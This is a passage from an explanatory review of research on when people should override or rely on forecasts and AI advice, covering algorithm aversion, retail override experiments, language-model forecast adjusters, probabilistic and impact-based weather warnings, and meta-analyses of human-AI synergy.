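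Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people may be seeking exceptional accuracy rather than avoiding algorithms as such. Suppose a model is always wrong by 10 units, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and wrong by 25 units the other half. The model's average error is 10, compared with 12.5 for the person. But someone who cares a lot about the difference between 0 and 10, and much less about the difference between 10 and 25, will prefer the person. A company whose costs rise in proportion to the error would do better with the model.

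Yet the pilots, students and radiologists who followed wrong advice did not avoid computers. In Klingbeil's trust game, advice had a significant effect only when it was labelled as coming from an AI. A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, summarised by MIT Sloan (2025), found that people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than a person and the task does not need personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer a human. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of two decades of experiments on consumers, found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It concluded that this aversion depends strongly on context and is changing quickly.

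People's earlier experience with the system may explain part of the difference. Dietvorst's participants avoided algorithms after seeing them make errors, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had first seen a run of correct suggestions. If so, the same reviewer could rely on a system too much in its first month and too little after its first public failure, even if its accuracy had not changed.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Dietvorst and colleagues report that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A company could therefore get planners to use a forecast by letting them make small changes to it. Small changes do little harm, but they are also the least likely to reflect real knowledge. A strict limit on the size of changes would block the large ones that planners make when they know about something the forecast doesn't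 account for.

### Averaging two forecasts when only one person knows the news

Even a planner who neither dislikes the system nor trusts it too much can combine its forecast with their own in the wrong way. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes one such mistake, called naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's about the same weight every time. The weight should depend on whether they have information the algorithm lacks.

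Suppose a shop normally sells 100 crates of water a week, and the system forecasts this correctly. The shop's planner is a little pessimistic and would guess 80. One week a festival takes place nearby, which the system has no data on. The planner correctly expects the festival to add 40 crates, so guesses 120. Actual sales that week are 140.

| | Ordinary week | Festival week |
|---|---|---|
| System's forecast | 100 | 100 |
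| Planner's own forecast | 80 | 120 |
| Average of the two | 90 | 110 |
| System's forecast plus the festival effect | 100 | 140 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 140 |

The average is off by 10 crates in the ordinary week and 30 in the festival week. The planner gives the system's forecast too little weight when they know nothing extra (underreliance) and too much when they know about the festival (overreliance).

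No other fixed weight would help. If the planner gives their own forecast a weight of w, the error is 20w in the ordinary week and 40 − 20w in the festival week, so the total is always 40. Using the system's forecast in the ordinary week and the planner's in the festival week cuts the total to 20. Adding the festival effect to the system's forecast removes the error, because it leaves out the planner's pessimism about normal sales.

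Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether people tend to average an algorithm's forecast with their own, giving the algorithm a constant weight. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. The researchers found this bias and estimated that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, they told participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which cut error by 34%.

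*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion with mathematical models. It proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it has not used, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves that this leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. An officer at the flood desk who knows that a pumping station has failed would estimate only how much the failure adds to the flood risk.

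This kind of fuller display helped people decide better, at least online. It listed the information the system had, which lets a reviewer work out what is missing. A probability or a confidence score does not do this. The planner could read "90% confident" next to the forecast of 100 crates and still not know whether the system had any information about the festival.

### A field experiment on merchants' overrides

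Comparing forecasts with sales shows whether the original or the changed forecast was closer, but companies care about profit. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested how overrides affected profit at an American car-parts retailer. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the trial.

Shelf space is valuable to car parts retailers because each car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which don't fit other models, and a customer whose car has broken down will not wait for a back order. One retailer built an AI tool that used car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part in each shop, and flagged poor sellers for removal. The merchants who managed the product range rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations and kept the products.

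That rejection rate could not show whether the merchants were right. Hospitals have the same problem with alerts. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts matter. One doctor may read all 100 and dismiss exactly the 90 that don't matter. Another may have stopped reading and dismiss 90 at random, missing about nine of the ten that matter. Both dismiss 90%, so the hospital has to check the dismissed alerts to find out whether each doctor was right.

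In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. A retailer followed merchants' overrides of its automated tool in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market but lowered it for established and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range. New parts have little sales history for a model to learn from, but merchants can find out about them in other ways. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore sees early which parts are failing, and the merchants regularly talk to the manufacturer's employees.

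Because the shops were chosen at random, this is much stronger evidence on the overall effect of overrides than the earlier company data, though it comes from only one retailer in an unusual trade. The retailer could keep most of the benefit by accepting overrides only for new products, but merchants might then treat every doubtful product as new or put less effort into gathering information. George Mason University suggests instead that merchants choose which products to stock and the algorithm allocate them to shops.

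### When should a person be able to add anything?

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) studies this question mathematically for one simple kind of override. A petrol station's algorithm recommends a price of $5.10 a gallon. The manager sees that a nearby station charges $4.80 and decides that $5.00 is the most customers will accept. The final price is the lower of the algorithm's price and the manager's cap, in this case $5.00. If the algorithm had recommended $4.90, the manager would not have changed it.

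Chen and colleagues show that such a cap usually brings no benefit if the algorithm approaches the best possible decision as it gets more data, while the manager's rule stays the same. With enough data, the cap mostly blocks prices that were right. They identify three situations in which it can still help:

- the algorithm lacks relevant knowledge, such as what competitors charge
- it assumes the wrong kind of relationship, for example that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises
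- errors have contaminated its data

The car-parts merchants fit this account well. They had information about new products that the algorithm lacked, while the algorithm had years of sales data on old products.

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) compared three levels of human involvement in machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 products in online retail in China. At the lowest level, people only helped to design the system. At the middle level, they intervened in the main steps of each prediction, and at the highest, they intervened in every step. Human involvement helped most for long-range forecasts with low uncertainty. It was least likely to help for short-range forecasts with high uncertainty.

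This seems to conflict with Sanders and Ritzman's finding that planners did best with highly variable products. This may be partly because the older study used a statistical method, and machine learning can find patterns that such a method misses. Planners can also add useful information when demand varies because of promotions they know about, but not when it varies at random. Fildes and colleagues found that adjustments did better when sales were less noisy, which supports this reading. Revilla and colleagues also compared similar products instead of assigning them at random, so other differences could have affected their results.

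### Can AI make the adjustments?

Most of the human advantage in these studies comes from knowing the context, such as a festival, a promotion or a conversation with a supplier. Language models can now read about some of these things too, so how much a reviewer can add increasingly depends on how well AI uses that information.

In early 2026, people could still improve on a language model's stock-ordering recommendations, according to experiments described in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026). The model was given the output of a conventional ordering algorithm. People often stepped in just after a jump in demand, and they ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. They also noticed when an order had got lost and would never arrive. The model sometimes missed this and kept following the conventional algorithm, so it ordered too little.

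The paper concludes that people and language models add value through the same type of reasoning. If so, people's advantage comes from cases where the model misses something it could have noticed, and better models should shrink that advantage. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-augmented predictions* that people who made forecasts themselves were more accurate with help from a language-model assistant.

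By late 2026, AI agents could research and revise forecasts on their own. *CastWorld* (2026), a benchmark from November, describes how DeepSeek-V4-Flash forecast a week of calls to New York City's 311 service line from 28 days of data. The model questioned the initial forecast, checked the calendar and the weather, and found that rain had little connection with the number of calls. It then raised Monday's figure but did not adjust for rain. The revision reduced error by about 10%. Many of the planners in the four companies would have done better if they had also avoided adjustments that the evidence didn't support, but a single example can't show how often the agent does this.

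Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, propose having language-model agents make the planner's adjustments under strict rules. The agent edits a copy of the forecast, by scaling the figures for a range of dates or replacing the figures for particular days, and cannot alter the original or past data. Each edit must come with evidence and a confidence level, and the software can reject edits that repeat or contradict earlier ones. The agent is also instructed not to adjust for events that the forecast already accounts for. Once the actual figures arrive, the system compares them with both versions and stores a lesson for next time. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues recommended much the same record-keeping for human planners.

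Liao and colleagues, who work at the travel company Trip.com, tested the agent on ticket sales for one Chinese air route. The original forecast, from the general-purpose model TimesFM, missed the drop in sales over the Spring Festival holiday. The agent looked up the same holiday in the previous year and replaced the forecast figures day by day. Its average error over the holiday was 33%, compared with 263% for the original forecast and 156% for Prophet, a standard statistical model that included holiday dates.

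In a longer test, over 126 days with four holidays, the agent had the lowest error on every holiday. But its average absolute error over the whole period was slightly higher than Prophet's, at 185.7 compared with 182.9 in the study's rescaled units. The published figures imply that its error on the 106 ordinary days was about 205, almost the same as the original forecast's 204 and well above Prophet's 153. The agent made large changes where it had a specific reason, and otherwise left the forecast's accuracy roughly unchanged. A good reviewer should behave this way, but on ordinary days the company would have gained more from a better original forecast.

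The stored lessons raised the agent's error from 12.4% to 13.2% in one week and lowered it from 8.0% to 5.2% in the next. Liao and colleagues compared the agent only with other models. Any planner at a Chinese travel company knows about Spring Festival, so outperforming a forecast that didn't account for it does not show that the agent can replace the planner.

The rules make an agent's changes easy to check and undo, but they cannot ensure that the changes are right. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes another system that uses AI judgment to adjust forecasts, and reports failures similar to those Fildes and Goodwin found. The system sometimes moved a forecast in the wrong direction, or changed one that was already close to the truth. In both cases, similar past periods generally supported the change, so a reviewer who saw only that evidence would probably have approved it. To catch the mistake,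 the reviewer would need to know something about the current period that the system did not, as the car-parts merchants did when a supplier told them that a new part was starting to fail.

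## Do people act on information about a forecast's uncertainty and likely impact?

Few reviewers have a supplier who tells them what the model has missed. Most rely on what is on the screen, which may also show the forecast's uncertainty and the likely impact of the forecast event. Much of the evidence on whether this extra information helps comes from experiments with weather forecasts.

### Salting roads with and without a probability

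Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested how people use probabilities with a computer game much like the car-park example of Wu and colleagues. Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each night they saw a forecast low temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty, so salting paid off on average when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. After each decision they saw the actual temperature, and those who managed their budget well won a few real dollars.

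The first experiment had 304 students in four groups. One group saw only the forecast temperature. Another also received a recommendation, which applied the 17% rule correctly every night. The other two saw the temperature and the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 days like this one. The table shows results for the roughly 150 students who began with the more accurate half of the forecasts.

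| | Temperature only | With recommendation | With percentage | With frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted when the chance was 10–16% (not worth it) | 30% | 22% | 10% | 21% |
| Salted when the chance was 17–23% (worth it) | 49% | 49% | 35% | 46% |
| Average loss per night above the minimum | $330 | $293 | $223 | $205 |

Students who saw the chance of freezing, in either form, lost significantly less than those who saw only the temperature. The recommendation made no significant difference, although anyone who always followed it would have had no avoidable losses.

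Unlike the pilots and radiologists who followed wrong advice, these students abandoned good advice. On average they followed the recommendation for three nights and then gave up on it, probably because about 60% of the nights with advice to salt turned out to be above freezing. A student who had seen "20%" could make sense of a night above freezing, but one who had seen only "salt" seemed to have wasted $1,000 on bad advice. In a second experiment, Joslyn and LeClerc explained the rule to some students, either with the arithmetic or with a plain account of why it saves money in the long run. Neither explanation reduced their losses.

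Seeing the percentage also made some decisions worse. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the percentage salted less often than those who saw only the temperature. They probably thought such a small chance was not worth $1,000. Of the 155 students who saw a percentage or a frequency, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those in the percentage group who mentioned a cut-off put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. They used the probability but applied the wrong threshold. An officer at the flood desk who made the same mistake would decide against evacuation at a 20% chance of flooding, although evacuation is worthwhile above 12.5%.

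### False alarms and trust

Forecasters worry that people stop listening after too many false alarms, and one proposed remedy is to warn less often. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, compared warning less often with adding a probability. They used the same game with 388 students and a penalty of $5,000, which made salting worthwhile at a 20% chance or higher. The computer recommended salting once the chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group.

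Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% reduced the share of false alarms only from 64% to 60%, and it did not significantly change how often students complied or how well they decided. Adding the probability improved both. With the cut-off at the correct 20%, the average expected loss per night was:

- $1,084 with the temperature only
- $1,050 with the temperature and the recommendation
- $991 with the temperature, the recommendation and the probability

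A perfect player would have lost $920, so the students with the fullest display avoided more than half of the first group's avoidable losses. But a player who salted every night without reading anything would have lost $1,000. The two groups that weren't shown a probability lost more than that, and the group shown one lost only slightly less.

The effect on trust was smaller. With the correct cut-off, showing the probability raised average trust from 2.42 to 2.83 on a six-point scale. That increase was not quite statistically significant, but the increase across all four cut-offs was. A probability may help people tolerate the occasional false alarm. But in the earlier experiment, students who began with the less accurate forecasts trusted the later, better ones less than other students did, and seeing a probability made no significant difference to them.

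### Tornado warnings

Road managers can learn from making the same choice every winter night, but few people get much practice at sheltering from tornadoes. The US National Weather Service warns of tornadoes by drawing a polygon on a map. Everyone inside it gets the same warning, although a tornado is more likely in some parts than in others.

Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, compared the plain warning polygon with five formats that added the likelihood of a tornado. Two of the formats used colour and three used only numbers. In both of their experiments, people shown any of the five understood the likelihood better and trusted the warning more.

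People who saw probabilities also made better decisions overall than people with the plain polygon when the polygon's edge marked roughly a 30% chance, but they did no better when it marked a 10% chance. With the 10% edge, they made more correct decisions where the chance was high but fewer where it was low. As in the road-salting game, people with a number tended to wait when the chance was small, even if the stakes justified acting.

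Interviews by Qin and colleagues suggest that not sheltering when the forecast probability is low may be less dangerous than it looks. People who had experienced tornadoes said they would not shelter at a 10% chance, but would look for more information and pass it on. In an experiment where the only options are "shelter" and "don't shelter", their response would be recorded as ignoring the warning.

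Real warnings also change as a storm approaches, and people might not keep up with percentages that keep changing. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, gave 489 students 40 virtual storms, each with seven forecast updates. Students lost about 300 points if they went to a shelter at first, slightly more with each update, and 1,500 if a tornado struck and they had not sheltered. Some students saw the official categories, in which a "watch" means tornadoes are possible and a "warning" means one is imminent or under way. Others saw colours, percentages or ranges of percentages.

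Students shown percentages understood the likelihood best, made the best decisions and trusted the forecast most. Those shown colours overestimated the likelihood, confused it with severity and trusted the forecast least. Weather maps often use colour for wind speed or rainfall, so people may think they know what the colours mean and skip the legend.

*The Impact of Color-Coded Uncertainty on Understanding and Decision-Making*, a 2019 master's thesis from the same university, describes a very similar forty-storm experiment. Students who saw the official categories, watches and warnings, took the cautious option most often, but those who saw numerical probabilities made better decisions. A weather service that judged its warnings only by how many people took shelter would therefore have chosen the official categories over the format that led to better decisions.

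### Ranges, frequencies and who can use them

A forecaster can also show uncertainty as a range. Roulston and colleagues (2006), who devised the original road-salting game, found that people made better decisions when the forecast temperature came with a margin of error, even when the forecast gave no probability of freezing. But ranges are easy to misread. Gulacsik and colleagues describe a study by Savelli and Joslyn (2013) in which a bracket marked the range that should contain the overnight low 80% of the time. Some people thought its ends were the night's low and the day's high. A stock planner who sees a sales forecast of 400 to 600 units could similarly read it as 400 in a slow week and 600 in a busy one.

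Stating a risk as a frequency rather than a percentage can make it feel larger. Slovic and colleagues (2000) told some clinicians that a psychiatric patient had a 10% chance of committing violence, and told others that 10 out of 100 patients like him would do so. The second group rated him as more dangerous. In the road-salting game, students given frequencies also salted more than students given percentages, whether or not it was worthwhile. A designer might use frequencies to get people to take small risks seriously, but this would make people more cautious in general rather than better at telling when to act.

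Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, summarises her group's work and concludes that people don't need higher education to benefit from probability forecasts, although critics often argue that ordinary people can't understand them. Patt (2001) found something similar with Zimbabwean farmers, many of whom had little formal schooling. The farmers chose between maize and millet, then spun a wheel that showed the chances of a wet or a dry year, and their choices improved over several rounds. However, Grounds and Joslyn (2018) found signs that probabilities did not help a small group of people with very poor number skills, though they did not make that group's decisions worse.

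### Probabilities beside AI advice

A reviewer of an AI system usually sees a confidence score, which is the estimated chance that the system's answer is right. The score mainly helps the reviewer decide whether to accept that answer. A freezing probability, by contrast, describes the weather, and the reviewer must still decide what to do about it.

In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people online to identify 32 pictures of plants and animals. For each picture, participants chose one of six labels on their own, then saw the labels ranked by an AI system and chose again. Half the participants also saw the system's probability for each label, as a number and a coloured bar.

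Participants were right 36% of the time on their own, 52% with the ranking, and 57% with the ranking and the probabilities. Their confidence hardly differed between the two displays, so it was closer to their accuracy when they saw the probabilities. However, always picking the system's first choice would have been right 59% of the time. Participants may therefore have gained from the probabilities mostly by deferring to the system more often when it gave its first choice a high probability. The experiment doesn't show that they became better at catching its mistakes.

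Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues also compared participants by how much they said they knew. The probabilities clearly improved accuracy on plants, which most participants knew little about, but not on animals, which they knew better. For animals, the probabilities lowered confidence among people who claimed a lot of knowledge and raised it among those who claimed little. Novices seem to have treated the system as an expert, and people with more knowledge seem to have treated it as a second opinion. But participants rated their own knowledge, and few if any were real experts.

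An organisation can also tell reviewers how accurate the system is in general. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (2025) compared advice from algorithms, from human experts and from systems that combine the two. People expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not follow their advice more than advice from the other sources. When people saw accuracy figures, they used advice from every source more, especially from the more accurate ones. This is a sensible response, but reviewers can't use a general figure to decide which cases to check, as they could with the case ratings in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

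Whether a rating of an individual case exposes an error can depend on the rating's format. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) reports an experiment in which 104 people answered emails to a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, an AI system ranked eight ready-made replies, and participants chose one. They knew the system's first choice was right 80% of the time. Half saw a decimal score beside each reply, and half saw a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the right reply was ranked second.

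| | Scores of first and second reply | Lights | Correct with scores | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| Second error | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

In the first case, the red light exaggerated the difference between the replies and probably put some people off the right one. In the second, the lights helped by hiding a misleading difference that the scores showed. Both replies had yellow lights, so people had to read them to decide. This explanation is tentative because there were only two errors and every group saw some kind of rating. The scores group also did better on one email, and Markus and colleagues could not explain why. Still, most people in every group rejected the system's wrong first choice, which is encouraging compared with the results for radiologists.

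### Telling people what the weather will do

People told the probability of strong wind must still work out what strong wind would mean for them. A standard warning might forecast 100 millimetres of rain, a number many people cannot interpret. An impact-based warning would add that roads may flood and trains may run late.

The UK's Met Office has based its warnings on both likelihood and impact since 2011. Its forecasters place each event on a grid of likelihood against severity of impact, and the position determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. The public usually sees only the colour. Amber can therefore mean either that moderate disruption is likely or that severe damage is possible but unlikely, and people would need to prepare differently for each.

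Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response to severe weather warnings*, tested how people respond when they learn which combination of likelihood and impact an amber warning represents. They showed hypothetical wind warnings to 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and the Humber. One group saw only the colour, a second also read how likely and how severe the impacts would be, and a third saw this text with the grid.

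People with the extra information responded most strongly to a red warning, which meant that severe impacts were likely, and next most strongly to an amber warning for likely but moderate impacts. An amber warning for unlikely but severe impacts ranked lowest on every measure: how likely and how severe people thought the event was, how much it concerned them, how far they trusted the warning and what they intended to do. They clearly took the likelihood into account, but they also rated the severe event as less severe than the moderate one, contrary to the warnings. Some may have meant the severity they expected on average, allowing for the good chance that nothing would happen. Otherwise, they discounted the impact twice because of its low likelihood.

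That result fits the road-salting and tornado experiments. People use a probability, but when it is low, they tend to do too little about a severe threat. Taylor and colleagues also cite Mu and colleagues (2018), who found that showing people the grid improved their understanding and trust, but not their scores on a task where they chose whether to pay for protection.

Several other experiments have compared warnings with and without information about impacts. Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020) review this work in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* and report that impact information made people feel more threatened or concerned and helped them understand what could happen. They cite 2018 studies by Morss and colleagues, by Potter and colleagues in New Zealand, and by their own group. In their own group's study, participants imagined hiking in the Swiss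 mountains when a thunderstorm warning arrived, and those who read about likely impacts were more inclined to change their plans. Casteel (2016) asked people to imagine running a factory in the path of a tornado, and those with the impact-based warning were also more willing to act.

Not all the results were positive. Perreault and colleagues (2014) found that impact-based tornado warnings changed neither how credible people found the warning nor what they intended to do. Ripberger and colleagues (2014) found that describing worse consequences made people more likely to say they would protect themselves, but only up to a point. In all of these studies, participants were responding to an imagined storm.

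### A field experiment with real wind warnings

Weyrich and colleagues tested impact information during real storms. They worked with Wetter-Alarm, a Swiss weather app, from December 2018 to February 2019. Whenever the app issued a wind warning, it randomly gave people either the standard version or an impact-based one, which added a description of what wind of that severity does. Both versions described the type of hazard, its severity, the place and the time, and gave advice such as securing loose objects and keeping out of forests. A link at the end led to a short survey.

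More than 3,200 people completed the survey. Weyrich and colleagues excluded those who named a different severity level from the one in force, which left about 2,600. Of these, 1,426 said that the warning affected their safety or their daily routine, and the analysis of behaviour covers only them. Their answers were:

| Response to the warning | Share |
|---|---|
| Had already adapted their activities | 35.2% |
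| Had already cancelled activities or taken other protective measures | 25.7% |
| Planned to adapt | 22.7% |
| Planned to cancel or protect themselves | 6.9% |
| No change | 9% |

The impact text had no detectable effect on these responses (p = 0.963). People who read it did not find the warning more credible or understand it better, and they were only slightly more concerned for their safety. People responded more to severe warnings than to moderate ones, and more when they read the warning during the storm or in the six hours before it than when they read it earlier. Both effects were small. Lead time, the interval between reading the warning and the storm, accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour, and severity accounted for about 1%.

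With about 700 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. It didn't detect one, so the impact text in this app probably made little difference to how these users said they behaved. The reason is less clear.

### Did fear make the impact text unnecessary?

Weyrich and colleagues suggest that people in a real storm act on fear, and that a standard warning is enough to frighten them. On this view, people imagining a storm are not afraid, so they read carefully and the impact text influences them more. In support, they note that responses were stronger when the storm was closer and more severe, and they cite research on real emergencies. McCaughey and colleagues (2020) found that feelings drove evacuation during tsunami threats in Indonesia, and Gutteling and colleagues (2017) found that emotions and other people's behaviour best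 predicted how Dutch citizens responded to fire alerts on their phones.

The lead-time result is weaker support than it seems because of how Weyrich and colleagues scored behaviour. They gave 1 for doing nothing, 2 for planning to adapt, 3 for planning to cancel, 4 for having adapted and 5 for having cancelled. A user who reads the warning twelve hours ahead and decides to cancel the next day's trip would score 3, while one who reads it during the storm and drives a little more slowly would score 4. People who read a warning early have had less time to act on it, so they would tend to score lower even if they were just as frightened and eventually did as much.

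Feelings predicted behaviour in the survey, but so did understanding the threat and knowing how to respond. People also reported their feelings and behaviour at the same time, so having just cancelled a trip may have led someone to describe the storm as more frightening.

The result may have a simpler explanation in the design of the warnings. Both groups' warnings included advice on what to do, which most European weather services leave out of their standard warnings. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding impacts to advice, and its result may not apply where the standard warning gives no advice. The impact text also depended only on the severity level, which both groups could see, so anyone who already knew what a severe wind does to trees and roofs learned nothing new from it. Users of a weather app probably know this better than most people. Weyrich and colleagues accept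 that their respondents' interest in the weather and the small amount of added text may help to explain the result.

Self-selection among respondents could also have hidden an effect. The survey was voluntary, and people who ignored the warning were probably less likely to open the link, so it may have missed the people whom a description of falling trees might have prompted to act. Of the respondents who found the warning relevant, 91% reported some response or plan, which left little room for the impact text to increase that share. Respondents also judged the warning's relevance after reading it. If the impact text convinced some hesitant people that the wind would affect them, there would have been more mild responders among those in the impact-text group who found the warning relevant, lowering that group's average.

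Finally, Switzerland had no very severe wind that winter, whereas most of the earlier experiments used warnings of the most severe storms. People have the least experience of those storms, so a description can teach them the most. The difference in results between real and imagined storms may therefore be partly due to severity. To separate the effect of severity from that of being in a real storm, researchers would have to give the same text to people in a real storm and to people imagining one.

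### Intentions and behaviour

Two other studies give reason to doubt that stated concern or intentions carry over into behaviour. Taylor and colleagues describe their earlier survey of people in the UK after a severe wind in 2017. Those in amber areas had seen the risk as higher than those in yellow areas, but they did not report doing anything different. Some had misidentified the colour for their area, which may have made the comparison less reliable. Gulacsik and colleagues cite a study of US tornadoes between 2008 and 2010 in which people under a warning were no more likely to take shelter than people outside the warned area in the same county.

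Some people don't act even when a warning describes the worst possible impact. As Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned of "certain death", yet newspapers reported that about 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether more would have stayed after a milder warning. Some of those who stayed may have had no car or nowhere to go, and better information would not have helped them.

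The Swiss survey doesn't directly measure behaviour either, because people reported their own actions and nobody checked the reports. More importantly, the survey doesn't show whether those actions were right. Cancelling a trip scored highest even if the wind was moderate and the trip was safe, so a higher average might mean only that people were more cautious. The road-salting game is artificial, but there is a correct decision for each night.

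### From the public to professionals

Forecasters, emergency managers and officials widely believe that impact information adds value, according to interviews that Weyrich and colleagues cite. There is much less evidence on how professionals respond to it. Taylor and colleagues point out that many experiments on probabilities ask participants to play an organisation's decision-maker, such as a road manager. But the participants are usually students, who lack a real manager's training, colleagues and fear of blame.

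Expertise seems to matter, though perhaps not by making people more responsive to a particular way of showing uncertainty. In an experiment with forecasts of ice thickness, experts made more economically rational decisions than non-experts and inferred more uncertainty from the same forecasts. The way the forecast showed its uncertainty made no consistent difference to decisions. However, Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues cite work by Logg and colleagues (2019), who found that experts relied too little on advice from algorithms and became less accurate as a result.

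An officer at the flood desk differs from both the app users and the students. The officer is usually in no personal danger, so fear is less likely to make details irrelevant than it would be for someone in the storm. In that respect, the officer may be more like Casteel's imaginary factory manager than a Swiss commuter. The officer may also have hours to prepare and a written procedure to follow.

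The impact information on the officer's screen also differs from the Swiss text, which described what strong wind generally does, something an experienced officer would already know. The flood panel shows the losses and costs for this particular town. But the officer still has to calculate the right threshold, 12.5%, from those figures, and almost none of the students in the road-salting game did the equivalent calculation. A panel that showed the town's threshold next to the 20% would spare the officer that step.

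## Do explanations help people catch a wrong forecast?

Showing the town's threshold next to the flood probability does not help the officer notice a wrong forecast. Designers often try to help with this by adding an explanation of how the system arrived at its output.

An explanation may list the factors that raised or lowered a prediction, highlight the words or the part of an image that mattered most, or show similar past cases. Language models can also write their reasons in prose, which could help doctors verify a diagnosis, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The reviewer is supposed to notice when the reasons don't make sense. Suppose the flood model gives a low probability of flooding mainly because a gauge upstream reads low. An officer who knows that the gauge broke yesterday can reject the forecast. Similar past nights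 could also reveal a mistake if they all date from before the town built on its flood meadow.

### Why people with AI can beat people alone but lose to the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether reviewers add anything. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The main measure was human-AI synergy, the performance of person and system together minus that of whichever does better alone.

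Average synergy was −0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a test where it is 10 points, people with AI would score about 2.3 points below the better of people alone and AI alone. They would still score about 6.4 points (0.64 standard deviations) above people alone.

Two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, which used the same design for different tasks, show how both results can be true:

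| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who judged hotel reviews were 14 percentage points more accurate with the AI's help, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. For every 100 reviews, they rejected four more of its correct answers than its wrong ones. Alone, they were barely more accurate than a coin toss, so they had little basis for deciding when to disagree with it. People identifying birds were better at the task than the AI, and they corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes. The same pattern held across the experiments, with average synergy of +0.46 where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better.

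Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, compared with either the better of the two alone or people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should spend less effort on explanations and confidence ratings and more on dividing tasks between people and AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35, although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Individual studies can still find the opposite. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people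 working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which answered 71% of questions correctly, more than the average person.

The update found that people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI's answers came with explanations. But people can improve by following a good system more often, without catching any of its mistakes.

### Do explanations inform people or only persuade them?

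A study with a very accurate system would find that explanations improve decisions even if they only made people more likely to accept the system's answers. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, explanations raise the share of the system's answers that people accept by 10 percentage points, whether those answers are right or wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time, then for every 100 questions people gain nine correct answers and lose one. If it is right half the time, they gain five and lose five.

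Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had this problem. In one, people were 51% accurate at detecting deceptive reviews on their own and 75% accurate with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was 87% accurate. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

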